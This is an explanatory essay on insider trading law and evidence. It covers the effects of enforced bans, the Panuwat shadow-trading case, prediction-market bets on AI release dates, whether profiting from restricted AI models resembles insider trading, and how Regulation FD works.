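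### Evidence from countries that enforced a ban

Theory allows either answer, so much depends on what happened when countries banned insider trading. The best-known study, *The World Price of Insider Trading* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2002), found that 87 of the 103 countries with stock markets had a ban by the end of the 1990s, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone. Before 1990, 34 had a ban and 9 had prosecuted someone.

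This spread of dates let them compare markets before and after each step. They measured the cost of equity, which is the return investors require for holding a company's shares. The lower it is, the more cheaply companies can raise money. Their estimates used monthly share returns in 22 developed and 33 emerging markets between 1969 and 1998, adjusted for risk. They also allowed for differences in liquidity, exchange-rate risk and openness to foreign investors.

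Passing a law made no difference to the cost of equity, but the cost fell significantly after the first prosecution. The Economist's *The cost of inequity* (2000), which reported on an early version of the study, gave the average reduction as 5%. If this means a twentieth of the cost, a company that had to offer investors 10% a year could now offer 9.5%. This would be a large effect for a single prosecution, and presumably most of it came from investors expecting further enforcement.

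The measure is crude, as Bhattacharya and Daouk acknowledge. They count a country as not enforcing its law until the first prosecution, even if its regulator had settled cases out of court or deterred everyone from insider trading. Past returns are also an imperfect guide to the returns investors require. When investors start to accept a lower return, share prices jump, so the measured return rises for a while before it falls. This would tend to hide the effect they found.

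The main difficulty is that a government may start prosecuting insiders while also improving its courts and fighting corruption, and any of these could make investors more confident. Bhattacharya and Daouk (2009), in *When No Law is Better Than a Good Law*, returned to the same data with a method that allows bans, prosecutions and the cost of equity to influence one another. They confirmed that both bans and prosecutions were more likely when law and order or the quality of the bureaucracy improved. After they allowed for this, an enforced ban was still associated with a lower cost of equity in both developed and emerging markets. But their equation for the cost of equity did not include the quality of institutions, so better courts could still explain some of the fall.

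### Why an unenforced ban can do harm

The 2009 study also found that a ban without enforcement raised the cost of equity in emerging markets but had no significant effect in developed ones. Sorting countries by corruption instead showed that an unenforced ban lowered the cost in the less corrupt countries and raised it in the more corrupt ones. Three other ways of estimating how many people obey the law, including a survey measure of trust, gave no significant results. In both emerging and developed markets, an unenforced ban reduced liquidity and an enforced one improved it.

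Bhattacharya and Daouk explain this by supposing that some insiders obey the law even if nobody enforces it. The others then face less competition and can afford to collect better information. In the earlier Kyle model example, if the law deterred eight of the ten informed traders, each of the other two would earn about eight times as much, and the public would lose over 60% more.

Later work mostly confirms that bans help where institutions are strong. *Insider trading laws and stock price informativeness* tests Manne's claim about accurate prices in 48 countries from 1980 to 2003. It measures how much a company's share price moves independently of the market. After countries first enforced their bans, prices became more informative in developed markets, the opposite of what Manne would have expected. In emerging markets they barely changed, apparently because the market lost the information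 that insiders used to bring. Manne's argument may therefore have some force where few outsiders analyse companies.

*Insider Trading Laws and Stock Markets Around the World* found that countries with stricter laws also tend to have more accurate prices, more liquid markets and more widely spread share ownership, though this does not show which came first. Kwabi, Boateng and Adegbite studied 44 countries between 2001 and 2015 in *The impact of stringent insider trading laws and institutional quality* and found that strict laws lowered the cost of capital in combination with good institutions and foreign investment.

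Other studies that Bhattacharya and Daouk cite have more mixed results. One found that more analysts followed companies after a country began to enforce its ban, especially in emerging markets, which fits Fishman and Hagerty's view that insiders drive analysts away. Another found that insider trading became more common and more profitable after enforcement began, though harsher laws deterred it. A third found that restrictions on insider trading made reported earnings more opaque where controlling shareholders can easily take a company's wealth, presumably because those shareholders had found other ways to enrich themselves.

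Even strict enforcement has not ended insider trading. In the United States, the number of SEC cases rose from 20 in 1980 to 57 in 2011, and the chance that a convicted insider trader would go to prison rose tenfold between 1993 and 1999. Yet Bullard cites studies that found insiders routinely trading before earnings announcements, and suspicious trading before many mergers. Since insider trading continued, the cost of equity probably fell after a first prosecution because investors thought the practice had become risky enough for insiders to be less of a threat to them.

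## Testing the comparison with insider trading

Some people who profit from an unreleased model are insider traders in the ordinary legal sense. The clearest example is an employee who sells a software company's shares because she knows what her lab will release next week. The comparison with insider trading matters more when nobody has misused a secret, such as when a fund uses a restricted model to read public documents better than other investors can.

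### Trading on knowledge of an unreleased model

Suppose a lab will release a model on Thursday that can do a small firm's bookkeeping without help. An employee learns this on Monday and thinks of a listed company that sells bookkeeping software. She estimates a two in three chance that investors will see the release as a threat and the shares, now at $60, will fall by $9. Her knowledge is worth about $6 a share, or 10% of the price, which would interest any reasonable investor. She sells 20,000 shares short for $1.2 million. On Thursday the price drops to $51, and she buys the shares back for $1.02 million, making $180,000 before costs.

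She owed no duty to the software company or to the people who bought from her. But under the misappropriation theory, she is liable because she deceived her employer by secretly using its confidential plans for herself. An American court could make her give up her $180,000 profit and fine her up to three times that amount, or $540,000.

Her lawyers would probably argue that news about an AI lab is not inside information about a bookkeeping company. A similar question was central to *SEC v. Panuwat*, a case about what lawyers call shadow trading. Matthew Panuwat was an executive at Medivation, a drug company that Pfizer was about to buy. WilmerHale's *Looking Forward After the SEC's Victory in Shadow Trading Case* (2024) reports that he bought options in another drug company, Incyte, in August 2016, minutes after an email from Medivation's chief executive. Incyte had no part in the deal, but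 its shares rose when the news came out, and Panuwat sold at a significant profit, according to JD Supra's *SEC Wins Shadow Insider Trading Trial*.

In April 2024 a jury took little more than two hours to find Panuwat liable. The trial judge had reasoned that the news was material to Incyte because Medivation and Incyte belonged to the same niche of the drug industry. According to Proskauer, the SEC based Panuwat's duty on Medivation's insider trading policy, a confidentiality agreement he had signed, and the general duty of an employee entrusted with an employer's information. The SEC did not have to prove that he knew Medivation prohibited the trades, because the judge thought that requiring such proof would largely defeat the purpose of the duty (quoted in Patterson Belknap's *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty*). In September 2024 the judge refused a new trial and ordered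 Panuwat to pay $321,000 (Eslinger 2024, *Exec Denied New Trial In 'Shadow Trading' Case, Fined $321K*). This was three times his profit, which was therefore about $107,000.

Panuwat appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which heard the case on June 11, 2026 and appears not to have ruled yet. Much of the argument was about one sentence in Medivation's policy, which barred employees from using inside information to trade the securities of "another publicly traded company" and then listed collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers and competitors. Panuwat says that the list is complete and that Incyte, whose drugs treated different cancers, was none of these. The trial judge had read the list as examples. Akin's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that one appeal judge called the SEC's reading a "stretch", while another suggested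 that any evidence of competition between the two companies might be enough to uphold the verdict. Akin's lawyers concluded from the hearing that Panuwat could at most hope for a new trial. If the Ninth Circuit upholds the verdict, it will be the first federal appeals court to accept shadow trading as insider trading, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*.

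The wording of the lab's policy could therefore decide the bookkeeping case. If the policy bars staff from using confidential information to trade any company's shares, the employee has little defence. If it mentions only the lab's own shares, the SEC would have to rely on her general duty as a trusted employee, and it is uncertain how far that duty extends beyond a written policy. She would also have a better defence if she had shorted a fund of 100 software companies, because one release might barely move the fund's price.

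A partner's staff could break the same rule. Suppose a bank tests the bookkeeping model before release, and one of the bank's traders hears about it and shorts the same shares. Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-2, a promise to keep information confidential is enough to create a duty to its source, though at least one court has doubted this. *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, a guide for financial firms by Michael, Griswold and colleagues, points out that confidentiality agreements may also forbid using the information for any financial benefit.

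If the lab itself shorted the software company before releasing its model, Rule 10b-5 would probably not prohibit the trade. The lab would be using its own secret, much as a bidder does when it buys shares in its target, and would not be deceiving anyone who had entrusted it with information.

Employees of a publicly traded lab can also trade its shares. If they trade on what they know about an unreleased model, they commit the oldest kind of insider trading, because they owe a duty to the shareholders they trade with. On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), applying to sell shares to the public. In July, Reuters cited a report that Anthropic was considering making all employees sell their shares through preset plans, which companies normally require only of top executives and some finance and legal staff. Such a plan protects an employee only if she sets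 it up when she has no material nonpublic information. If a lab usually has a better model in-house than the one it sells, many of its employees may rarely meet that condition.

### Bets on release dates

A preset plan for selling shares does not cover an employee who bets on when a model will come out. Suppose a prediction market contract costs 30 cents and pays $1 if a lab releases its next model by Friday. An employee who knows the release is on Thursday can buy 10,000 contracts for $3,000 and collect $10,000. She doesn't need to guess how investors will react, and the people who sold her the contracts lose the $7,000 she gains.

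In December 2025 a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, The Information reported. The bets look suspicious, but a few lucky guesses among many bets would look the same. The case of the employee whom OpenAI fired is stronger, because the company investigated and concluded that the person had used its confidential information, though it has not published the details of the trades.

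OpenAI had updated its policy shortly before to ban such bets explicitly. Few companies had an explicit ban by March 2026, when Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) described answers from more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and hedge funds. Others have since added rules. The code of conduct at Seagate, a data storage company, bars employees from speculating on Seagate itself and names Polymarket and Kalshi, the two best-known prediction markets. Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* also quotes a spokesperson for the internet company GoDaddy, who said GoDaddy had extended its policy partly because existing insider trading laws did not govern these markets.

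US prosecutors disagree, and have charged a Google engineer over bets on the company's search rankings, though those bets did not involve AI releases. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York lists the charges as commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, and alleges that he violated duties to his employer. This is the misappropriation theory again, applied under commodities law instead of securities law. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, filed a civil complaint the same day, according to Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026). The charges remain unproven, and the engineer's lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss them.

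In October, another Manhattan judge was considering whether a former soldier's bet on the removal of Venezuela's president could count as insider trading (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). If the courts reject the prosecutors' theory, AI labs that want to stop their staff from betting on releases will have to rely mainly on their own rules and the threat of dismissal.

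### Six points of comparison

The other ways of profiting from a restricted model usually break no rule of this kind. Whether they resemble insider trading depends on six points:

- whether the advantage is information or a capability
- whether the holder owes a duty to the people harmed
- whether there is an identifiable loser
- whether outsiders can catch up by lawful effort
- whether the privilege rewards something useful
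- whether openness would itself do harm

These come from the arguments for and against banning insider trading. No court or regulator has applied them to AI models.

Inside information loses its value once it is announced, but a restricted model keeps producing new conclusions. If the model helps a fund find one mispriced share a week, and the fund makes $20,000 from each find, it earns $260,000 in 13 weeks. Publishing the model's test scores would not end this advantage, because outsiders still could not use the model. But the harm may be much the same as with insider trading. Gesmer Updegrove's *AI, MNPI, and the SEC* notes that a model can produce insights that are "the economic equivalent of insider knowledge" without having taken in any secrets. The difference therefore matters more for the choice of remedy than for the size of the loss.

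Insider trading can be illegal even when the trader owes no duty to the people harmed, so the lack of such a duty distinguishes privileged access to AI models less clearly than it first appears. Manabat stresses in *Artificial Insider* that the Supreme Court has recognised no general duty among everyone in the market. O'Hagan owed nothing to the people who sold him Pillsbury shares, but the Court still upheld the theory behind his prosecution. The duty in such cases protects the owner of the secret, and if the owner is the lab, the lab can waive it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, but Delaware law gives the general public no right to sue them if they get the balance wrong.

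Insider trading harms people who are hard to identify, and American law does not always require identifying them. In June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the SEC does not have to prove that investors lost money in order to make people who break securities law give up their profits, according to Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Unanimously Upholds SEC Disgorgement Powers in Sripetch v. SEC* (2026). With restricted models, the loser is sometimes easier to identify, as when a drug company loses a patent race to a rival that had better AI. But companies regularly lose to better-equipped rivals, and customers often benefit, so identifying a loser makes harm easier to measure but does not show that anyone did wrong.

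No amount of lawful research would have revealed the executive's trial result before the announcement. Whether an outsider can match a restricted AI model depends on who the outsider is. OpenAI and Anthropic can each train models to match the other's, and both have repeatedly done so within months. An ordinary hedge fund or software company cannot afford to train a frontier model, so it has to wait for a public release or ask the lab for access, and if the lab refuses, offering more money does not help. Such a firm's inability to get the same advantage through its own efforts is the closest resemblance to insider trading, although it ends for each model once the public can buy an equally good one.

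An executive's privilege of trading on inside information rewards nothing useful, unless one accepts Manne's argument about inventors. A lab's early access is easier to defend, because the prospect of being ahead helps the lab pay for its next model. This defence does not cover an employee who bets on a release date, because the bet contributes nothing useful. Nor does it fully cover a partner that uses Mythos to repair critical software. The repairs are useful, but the partner can make them without profiting from its competitors' lack of access.

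Disclosure seldom does much harm in securities markets. Texas Gulf Sulphur had a good reason to keep its ore secret while it bought the surrounding land, and companies negotiating a takeover often need secrecy too, but such reasons are usually temporary. Releasing a model like Mythos could help attackers, so the reason for secrecy may last much longer. This is an objection to compulsory disclosure, but a much weaker one to the "abstain" half of "disclose or abstain", since a lab could keep a dangerous model secret and still refrain from using it to trade.

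### Verdicts on the five ways of profiting

In the table, "same wrong" means that the reasons for banning insider trading apply almost unchanged. "Related wrong" means that the holder breaks no recognised duty but takes money from people who cannot lawfully match its advantage, and that this money is not needed to reward useful work. "Ordinary competition" means that useful work mostly justifies the gain, even if a rival is hurt. The verdicts depend most on whether others can lawfully catch up and whether useful work justifies the gain. Existing duties count for less because a new rule could create a duty where none exists.

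| Way of profiting | Information or capability? | Duty to the people harmed? | Identifiable loser? | Can outsiders catch up? | Rewards useful work? | Would openness do harm? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trading or betting on news about a model | Information | Only when trading the lab's own shares; otherwise a duty to the lab | Other traders | No | No | Rarely | Same wrong |
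| Trading on a model's analysis of public facts | Capability | No | Other traders | Only with a comparable model or much more labour | Partly, since prices become more accurate | If it means releasing a dangerous model | Related wrong while access is closed |
| Finding flaws, inventions or proofs first | Capability | Usually no | Rivals in the same race | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes, especially with software flaws | Ordinary competition |
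| Competing with one's own customers | Capability, and sometimes customers' information | Only what the contract provides | Application developers | Not until the model's release | Yes, if the product is better | Sometimes | Ordinary competition, unless the lab misuses customers' data |
| Selling exclusive access | Capability | No | The buyer's rivals | No, if the lab turns them away | Partly, since the fee helps pay for the model | Sometimes | Related wrong if the buyer's gain comes mainly from the exclusion |

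The verdict on inventions is the easiest to dispute, because a patent can last 20 years even if the lead that won it lasted only three months. But a patent holder has to publish how the invention works, and society gets the drug. If 20 years is too long a reward for a three-month lead, that is probably a problem for patent law. The verdict covers software flaws only if the finder repairs or reports them. Using them to break into other people's computers is a different and more serious wrong.

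A lab that competes with its customers resembles a supermarket that sells its own cereal next to the famous brands. The brands may dislike it, but shoppers can pay less. But the lab would be abusing information entrusted to it, much as Chiarella did with his employer's documents, if it read a developer's confidential requests, copied the features that sell best and launched them on a model the developer cannot buy. Market power may be a separate reason to object, and competition law already covers that.

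Exclusive access is harder to judge, because exclusive licences are common in business and often useful. A company may be unwilling to spend $50 million adapting a model for hospitals if its competitors can get the same model the next day. That reason for exclusivity does not apply to a trading firm that makes no such investment and pays only to keep other traders out. The firm's deal is closer to the finance director's favour to one analyst than to insider trading, because the lab owns the advantage and agrees to share it.

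The first row also leaves out a lab that trades before its own release. Such a lab betrays nobody's confidence, so the Supreme Court's property argument would allow the trade. But the people on the other side lose just as much as when an employee trades in secret, and they have no lawful way to learn the release date. The trade is therefore at least a related wrong, unless the lab can show that the profit helped to pay for the model, as a bidder can with its profit on a target's shares.

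### Using a restricted model on public facts

Suppose a hedge fund has access to a model that other funds cannot buy. The fund gives the model 4,000 public documents, including court filings, safety complaints and import records, and the model predicts that a maker of water pumps will soon have to recall its main product. The shares trade at $50, but the fund now thinks they are worth $46. It sells 500,000 shares short and will make $2 million if the price falls to $46. The prediction is certainly important, and nobody else knows about it.

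Current American law generally allows this trade. Michael and colleagues explain that the breach of a duty distinguishes insider trading from lawful trading on an informational advantage. The fund got the documents from public sources and owes nothing to the pump maker's shareholders. Under what lawyers call the mosaic theory, an analyst may combine many small pieces of information into a valuable conclusion. Some pieces may be nonpublic, provided none is material by itself and no agreement forbids trading on them. A language model that connects 4,000 documents does this on a larger scale. No reported case has yet dealt with insider trading by or through an AI model, so the argument rests on cases about people.

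The rule also has practical justifications. If trading on superior analysis were illegal, nobody would pay for that analysis, and prices would be less accurate. A court would have to decide how much better a fund's software could be than its competitors' before the fund's trades became illegal. Funds have always differed in their computers, data and staff, so any such limit would be fairly arbitrary.

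The trade could become illegal if one of the 4,000 documents was a confidential memo from the pump maker's lawyers. Saying that only the model had read it would not help the fund. Michael and colleagues expect the SEC to look at the people who chose the data, set the model's permissions and reviewed its output. Brokers and investment advisers must also have reasonable safeguards against the misuse of inside information, even if nobody trades on it. Gesmer Updegrove cites a case in which the SEC alleged that the trading firm Virtu had left confidential data on customers' orders open to its own traders. Virtu paid a $2.5 million penalty.

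The outcome is harder to predict if the model's training data included confidential information. The model does not record which document led to which answer, so the SEC might be unable to prove that the fund used that information. If a lab trained a model on clients' trading records and then sold access to one fund, it would create this problem for the fund without the fund knowing.

The terms of access could matter too. Suppose the fund had promised the lab that it would use the model only to find flaws in the fund's own computer systems. If it then traded on the model's analysis, it would break its contract and deceive the lab. The SEC might argue that this is misappropriation, but O'Hagan took confidential information, whereas the fund used a tool on information that anybody could read. A court could reasonably decide either way. The lab could in any case cut off the fund's access if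 it found out.

Brudney's objection to advantages that others cannot lawfully erode fits this case better. Read narrowly, the objection concerns access to facts, and the pump documents are open to everyone. A rival with 50 analysts who each read eight documents a day could read all 4,000 in ten working days. At $600 per analyst per day, this would cost $300,000, well below the fund's $2 million profit. If the recall is a month away, the rival can catch up, and the restricted model only does the same work for less money. But the rival cannot catch up without a comparable model if the recall is three days away or if no team of analysts would notice the pattern.

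Brudney wrote in 1979 about confidential information, so applying his argument to a tool is an inference. The inference seems fair if a lab gives one fund access and refuses another that would accept the same price and conditions. The second fund is then shut out, just as it would be if an executive had tipped the first. The objection is weaker if the lab trades for itself with a model it built, because the prospect of trading profits may have helped finance the model, and other labs are free to build their own. The objection does not apply to a fund that writes better software than its competitors, because they can hire programmers and try to do the same.

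The argument also applies only until a comparable model goes on sale. Another fund can then buy it and search the same documents, and Brudney would not object if the first fund still made better use of it.

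## Regulation FD and its effects

Regulation FD, which took effect on October 23, 2000, was written to address cases like that of the finance director who warned one analyst about poor sales. A listed company may still keep important information to itself, but if it tells certain investors or market professionals, it has to tell everyone. The rule seems to have made favoured access less valuable, but also to have harmed small companies somewhat. Professional investors have kept part of their advantage.

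### What the rule requires

The SEC's *Part 243 — Regulation FD* (2000) sets out the full rule in four sections. The rule applies to issuers, which in practice means American companies listed on a US exchange and others that must file regular reports with the SEC. It does not apply to private companies, foreign governments or foreign private issuers, a category that includes most foreign companies whose shares trade in New York.

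Within a company, Regulation FD covers senior officials and anyone else who regularly talks to market professionals or shareholders. The SEC's explanation of the rule, *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), gives the example of an analyst who asks a store manager how business is going. The manager's answer would not normally be covered unless a senior official had told the manager to give it. The rule also does not cover an employee who leaks information in breach of duty, because that employee is not acting for the company. Insider trading law deals with the leak instead.

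The people on the receiving end must belong to one of four groups:

- brokers and dealers
- investment advisers and large institutional managers
- investment companies and hedge funds
- shareholders who can reasonably be expected to trade on what they hear

The SEC first proposed a rule covering disclosure to anyone outside the company. It narrowed the rule after companies objected that it would interfere with ordinary dealings with customers, suppliers and regulators. The rule also doesn't cover disclosure to journalists.

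A company must publish the information at the same time as any intentional disclosure, meaning one where the speaker knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information is both material and nonpublic. After an unintentional disclosure, the company must publish as soon as reasonably practicable once a senior official learns of the mistake and realises that the information was material and nonpublic. The deadline is 24 hours after that or the start of the next trading day on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. If the chief executive discovers the mistake at 11 a.m. on a Wednesday, the company has until 11 a.m. on Thursday. If she discovers it on Friday evening, the company has until the market opens on Monday.

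A company can publish information by filing a Form 8-K, the SEC's form for important news between regular reports, or by any other method reasonably designed to reach the public. The SEC suggested a press release followed by a conference call that anyone can listen to.

The main exclusions are for people who owe the company a duty of trust, such as its lawyers, and for anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. The agreement can be oral, and the company can obtain it after the conversation as long as the other person has not yet traded or told anyone. Another exclusion covers most communications about a registered sale of shares, which has its own disclosure rules.

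Many companies wanted a fixed list of what counts as material. The SEC refused, but it named some types of information that companies should check carefully, including earnings, mergers and "new products or discoveries". A company can't get around the rule by giving out important news in small pieces. But it can give an analyst a detail that would mean nothing to an ordinary investor, even if that detail is all she needs to complete her mosaic.

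Investors who lose money because of a selective disclosure cannot sue under Regulation FD. Failing to publish what the rule requires is not by itself a breach of Rule 10b-5, so enforcement is up to the SEC, which can seek orders and fines against the company and the people responsible.

### Why the SEC adopted it

The SEC wanted to close the gap left by the personal benefit test in *Dirks*, because a finance director who wants a favourable report is usually trying to help the company, not herself. *Regulation FD Provides Firm Footing on Selective Disclosure High Wire* (Horgan, 2001) cites a 1998 survey in which 26% of responding companies admitted to selective disclosure. The true figure may have been higher, since companies had little reason to admit it.

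The SEC thought that selective disclosure had essentially the same economic effects as insider trading. It quoted Brudney's phrase "unerodable informational advantages" for what the favoured investors had. It also worried that if a company excluded critical analysts from its calls, the others would have a reason to write favourable reports, which could mislead even investors who never traded against anyone with a tip. Companies had once needed analysts to spread their news, but by 2000 they could reach shareholders directly over the internet.

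Nearly 6,000 people and organisations commented on the proposal. Most were individual investors, who supported it almost unanimously. Banks and lawyers warned that executives who could not tell what was material would stop talking. The SEC responded by ruling out private lawsuits and promising not to punish honest mistakes about materiality. It had considered prosecuting selective disclosure as insider trading, but chose a milder rule because it thought that winning such cases would frighten companies much more.

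### What happened to analysts and prices

If companies had been giving analysts news privately, analysts' reports should have moved share prices less after Regulation FD took effect in October 2000. Gintschel and Markov (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Regulation FD*, found that the average price movement caused by information from analysts fell by 28%.

*Sell-Side School Ties* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2010) provides more direct evidence that personal access had been valuable. It identifies analysts who had attended the same university as a senior officer of a company they covered. Before Regulation FD, these analysts' recommendations outperformed those of analysts without such ties by 9.36% a year. Afterwards the difference was nearly zero. In the United Kingdom, which did not change its rules at that time, the difference remained large throughout, so a worldwide change in share prices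 or in the work of analysts is unlikely to explain the American result.

Neither study shows whether companies published the information instead or stopped sharing it. *Regulation FD and the Financial Information Environment* (Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang, 2003) compared share prices before and after companies announced their earnings. If a share trades at $50 before the announcement and $54 after it, investors had missed $4 of news. These differences shrank after the rule took effect, so prices seem to have reflected more of the news in advance. Companies also published many more earnings forecasts. Analysts' forecasts did not become reliably better or worse.

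Bailey, Li and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation Fair Disclosure and Earnings Information*, also found that companies published more, but only about the current quarter. Analysts disagreed more and seemed to find later quarters harder to forecast. Companies may therefore have replaced private hints about their next results with public ones, without offering a public substitute for longer private conversations about where the business was going.

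Ordinary traders benefited in at least one way. In *The Impact of Regulation Fair Disclosure*, Eleswarapu, Thompson and Venkataraman (2004) found that the part of trading costs due to adverse selection fell around earnings announcements, and fell most for small companies and shares that are hard to trade. Kyle's model would predict such a fall if fewer traders had a tip.

But small companies may have lost more than they gained, since cheaper trading around earnings does little for a company that few investors have heard of. In *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital*, Gomes, Gorton and Madureira (2007) found that small companies lost on average 17% of the analysts who followed them, while large companies gained 7%. Small companies' cost of capital also rose, particularly if their business was complicated to explain. Analysts probably left because a private talk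 with the chief executive had been an easy way to learn about an obscure company, and without it many found large companies a better use of their time.

### The exemption for rating agencies

The SEC originally exempted credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a company is to repay its debts. It reasoned that the agencies publish their ratings, so the public eventually benefits from what they learn. The exemption created a natural experiment, because the agencies could still receive confidential information that share analysts had just lost access to.

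Jorion, Liu and Shi (2005), in *Informational Effects of Regulation FD*, found that share prices reacted much more strongly to both credit rating upgrades and downgrades after the rule took effect. Private information had apparently become more valuable to the few who still received it, as it does in Kyle's model when the number of informed traders falls. The agencies' clients and readers learned the rating but not the facts behind it.

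Congress ordered the SEC to end the exemption for credit rating agencies in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the agencies had given high ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. The SEC removed it that October. The government's online text of the regulation, the eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, no longer contains it. But the general exclusion still lets companies share information with a rating agency that promises to keep it confidential, so the practical change may have been small.

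### How much of this is due to the rule

In a 2013 review of the research, Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson found fairly good evidence that the rule had reduced selective disclosure, but mixed evidence on whether investors as a whole were better informed. Most of the signs of harm they found were among small and high-technology companies.

Technology shares were collapsing when Regulation FD took effect. In early 2001, American exchanges finished switching share prices from fractions to cents, which by itself made trading cheaper. The Enron scandal and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened accounting rules, followed within two years. Anyone who simply compares 1999 with 2001 could mistake the effects of these changes for effects of Regulation FD.

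The study of school ties deserves extra weight because it has a British comparison group. So does the study of rating agencies, because the rule treated them differently from analysts. The finding that small companies lost analysts is somewhat weaker. Comparing small companies with large ones removes changes that affected both equally, but the collapse of technology shares probably hit small companies harder. The finding is still plausible, and rule-makers should take it seriously because it suggests that most of the harm from equal disclosure falls on those with the least public attention.

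### Private meetings

Companies still meet privately with investors under the rule. Bengtzen reports in *Private Investor Meetings in Public Firms* that managers of large listed companies attend hundreds of these meetings a year, more than half of them with hedge funds. Brokers arrange many of the meetings for a fee, and investors spend billions of dollars on this service, known as corporate access.

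Investors who pay for private meetings with management may be getting a trading advantage as well as a better understanding of the business. In *What Are We Meeting For?*, Solomon and Soltes (2015) obtained one New York-listed company's records of all its one-on-one meetings with investors and found that investors who met management, particularly hedge funds, made better trading decisions. The study covers only one company, but a survey of 365 analysts by Brown, Call and colleagues (2015) suggests that the practice is more general. The analysts rated private contact with management as more useful for their forecasts than their own primary research or the company's latest financial reports.

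Bengtzen blames the design of the rule. It binds only the company, so an investor who hears something important may be free to trade on it at once, even if the company broke the rule by telling her, and the company need not ask her to wait. If the disclosure was a mistake, she may have a day or more before everybody else finds out. The executive who made the remark often decides whether it was material, and the SEC is more forgiving of an unplanned answer than of a prepared statement, which makes private conversations more attractive. When a company publishes the information, it does not have to reveal that somebody got it first, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same fund keeps benefiting from these mistakes.

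An investor relations employee at the computer maker Dell gave out unpublished results, and two investors made $62 million by trading on them. A federal appeals court decided in 2014 that this was not illegal insider trading, and the SEC did not allege a breach of Regulation FD.

### Siebel, AT&T and the size of the fines

Bengtzen counted 13 enforcement cases in the rule's first sixteen years. The SEC settled 12 of them, usually for small fines that the companies paid. The only one it took to court was against Siebel Systems, a software company.

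Siebel's finance chief spoke to investors at a private meeting and dinner in April 2003. According to the SEC, he was more optimistic about future sales than the company had been in public. Some of those present bought shares, and the price rose about 8% the next day. In 2005 a federal judge in New York dismissed the SEC's case because he thought the private and public remarks were the same in substance. He criticised the SEC for examining every word and verb tense too closely, and feared that this would discourage companies from speaking at all. After this, executives could fairly safely convey optimism in private as long as they kept roughly to their company's public themes.

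The SEC's next major court fight over the rule began in 2021, when it sued AT&T. It alleged that in spring 2016 three AT&T executives had called analysts at about 20 firms because falling smartphone sales were going to push the company's revenue below their forecasts. The analysts lowered their forecasts, and AT&T then narrowly beat the new average. In 2022 the judge refused to dismiss the case and rejected AT&T's argument that the rule violated its freedom of speech. AT&T settled that December for $6.25 million, without admitting wrongdoing, and each executive paid $25,000. The company's penalty was the largest yet under Regulation FD, but it equaled only about 20 minutes of AT&T's 2016 revenue.

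The case still matters because it confirmed that the rule can survive a constitutional challenge. The evidence was unusually strong because the executives had called so many firms with the same message. A hint to one fund manager over dinner would be much harder to prove.

### The case for telling only some investors

Jorgensen, Li and Melumad defend selective disclosure on theoretical grounds, arguing that it can make prices more informative by rewarding expertise. An example based on Kyle's model shows how this could happen. Suppose a drug company could reveal laboratory data that only a specialist can interpret, and that interpreting it costs $1.5 million. If only one specialist does the work, that specialist earns $2 million by trading and makes a profit. If two do it, each earns $943,000, which is less than the work costs.

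If the company publishes the data, every specialist has to worry that someone else will do the same analysis, so perhaps none of them will do it. If the company gives the data to only one specialist, she knows that nobody else will be analysing it, so she does the work, and her trading removes half of the uncertainty from the share price. The price is then more accurate than if everyone had received the data and nobody had analysed it, but ordinary traders lose $2 million to her.

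The finding that companies with complicated businesses suffered most from the rule fits this argument. But the argument holds only if companies share information with the people who can do most with it. The school-tie evidence suggests that many chose people they knew, because an advantage based on real expertise should have kept some of its value after the private hints stopped. If analysis costs only $50,000, as in the earlier example, 17 traders can afford it, and publishing the data makes the price more accurate and costs ordinary traders less.

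Regulation FD lets companies reward expertise to some extent, since they can give a specialist details that are immaterial to anyone else. An AI lab could make a similar argument for giving an unreleased model to the partner best able to use it, but it would have to show that it chose the partner for that reason.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Regulation FD's main section has not changed since 2011. Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Enhancements to Registered Offering Framework and Reporting Requirements* (2026) summarises two sets of proposals the SEC made in May 2026, one on share offerings and one on companies' regular reports. Neither appears to be aimed at selective disclosure.

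A separate proposal of May 5 could still affect Regulation FD indirectly by letting companies file financial reports twice a year instead of every quarter. Atkins (2026) points out in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* that companies would still decide for themselves how often to hold earnings calls. But lawyers writing on srfc.law warn that longer gaps between reports may leave executives with more unpublished information, and so with more opportunities to disclose it selectively.

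Enforcement may matter more than either change. The SEC now prioritizes fraud over technical violations, and Hodgkins argues in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale* that this has drastically reduced enforcement. Regulation FD is explicitly not an anti-fraud rule, so enforcing it will probably not be a priority.

### AI developers that are now covered

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Because the company is incorporated in Delaware, it can't use Regulation FD's exemption for foreign issuers. Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company have been subject to the rule for years, and SpaceX, which also develops AI models, listed in June. OpenAI had confidentially filed for a share sale by mid-2026, according to PitchBook (2026), but a confidential filing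 doesn't make a company subject to the rule. A private lab can tell favoured investors about an unreleased model without telling anyone else, as long as it doesn't deceive anybody.

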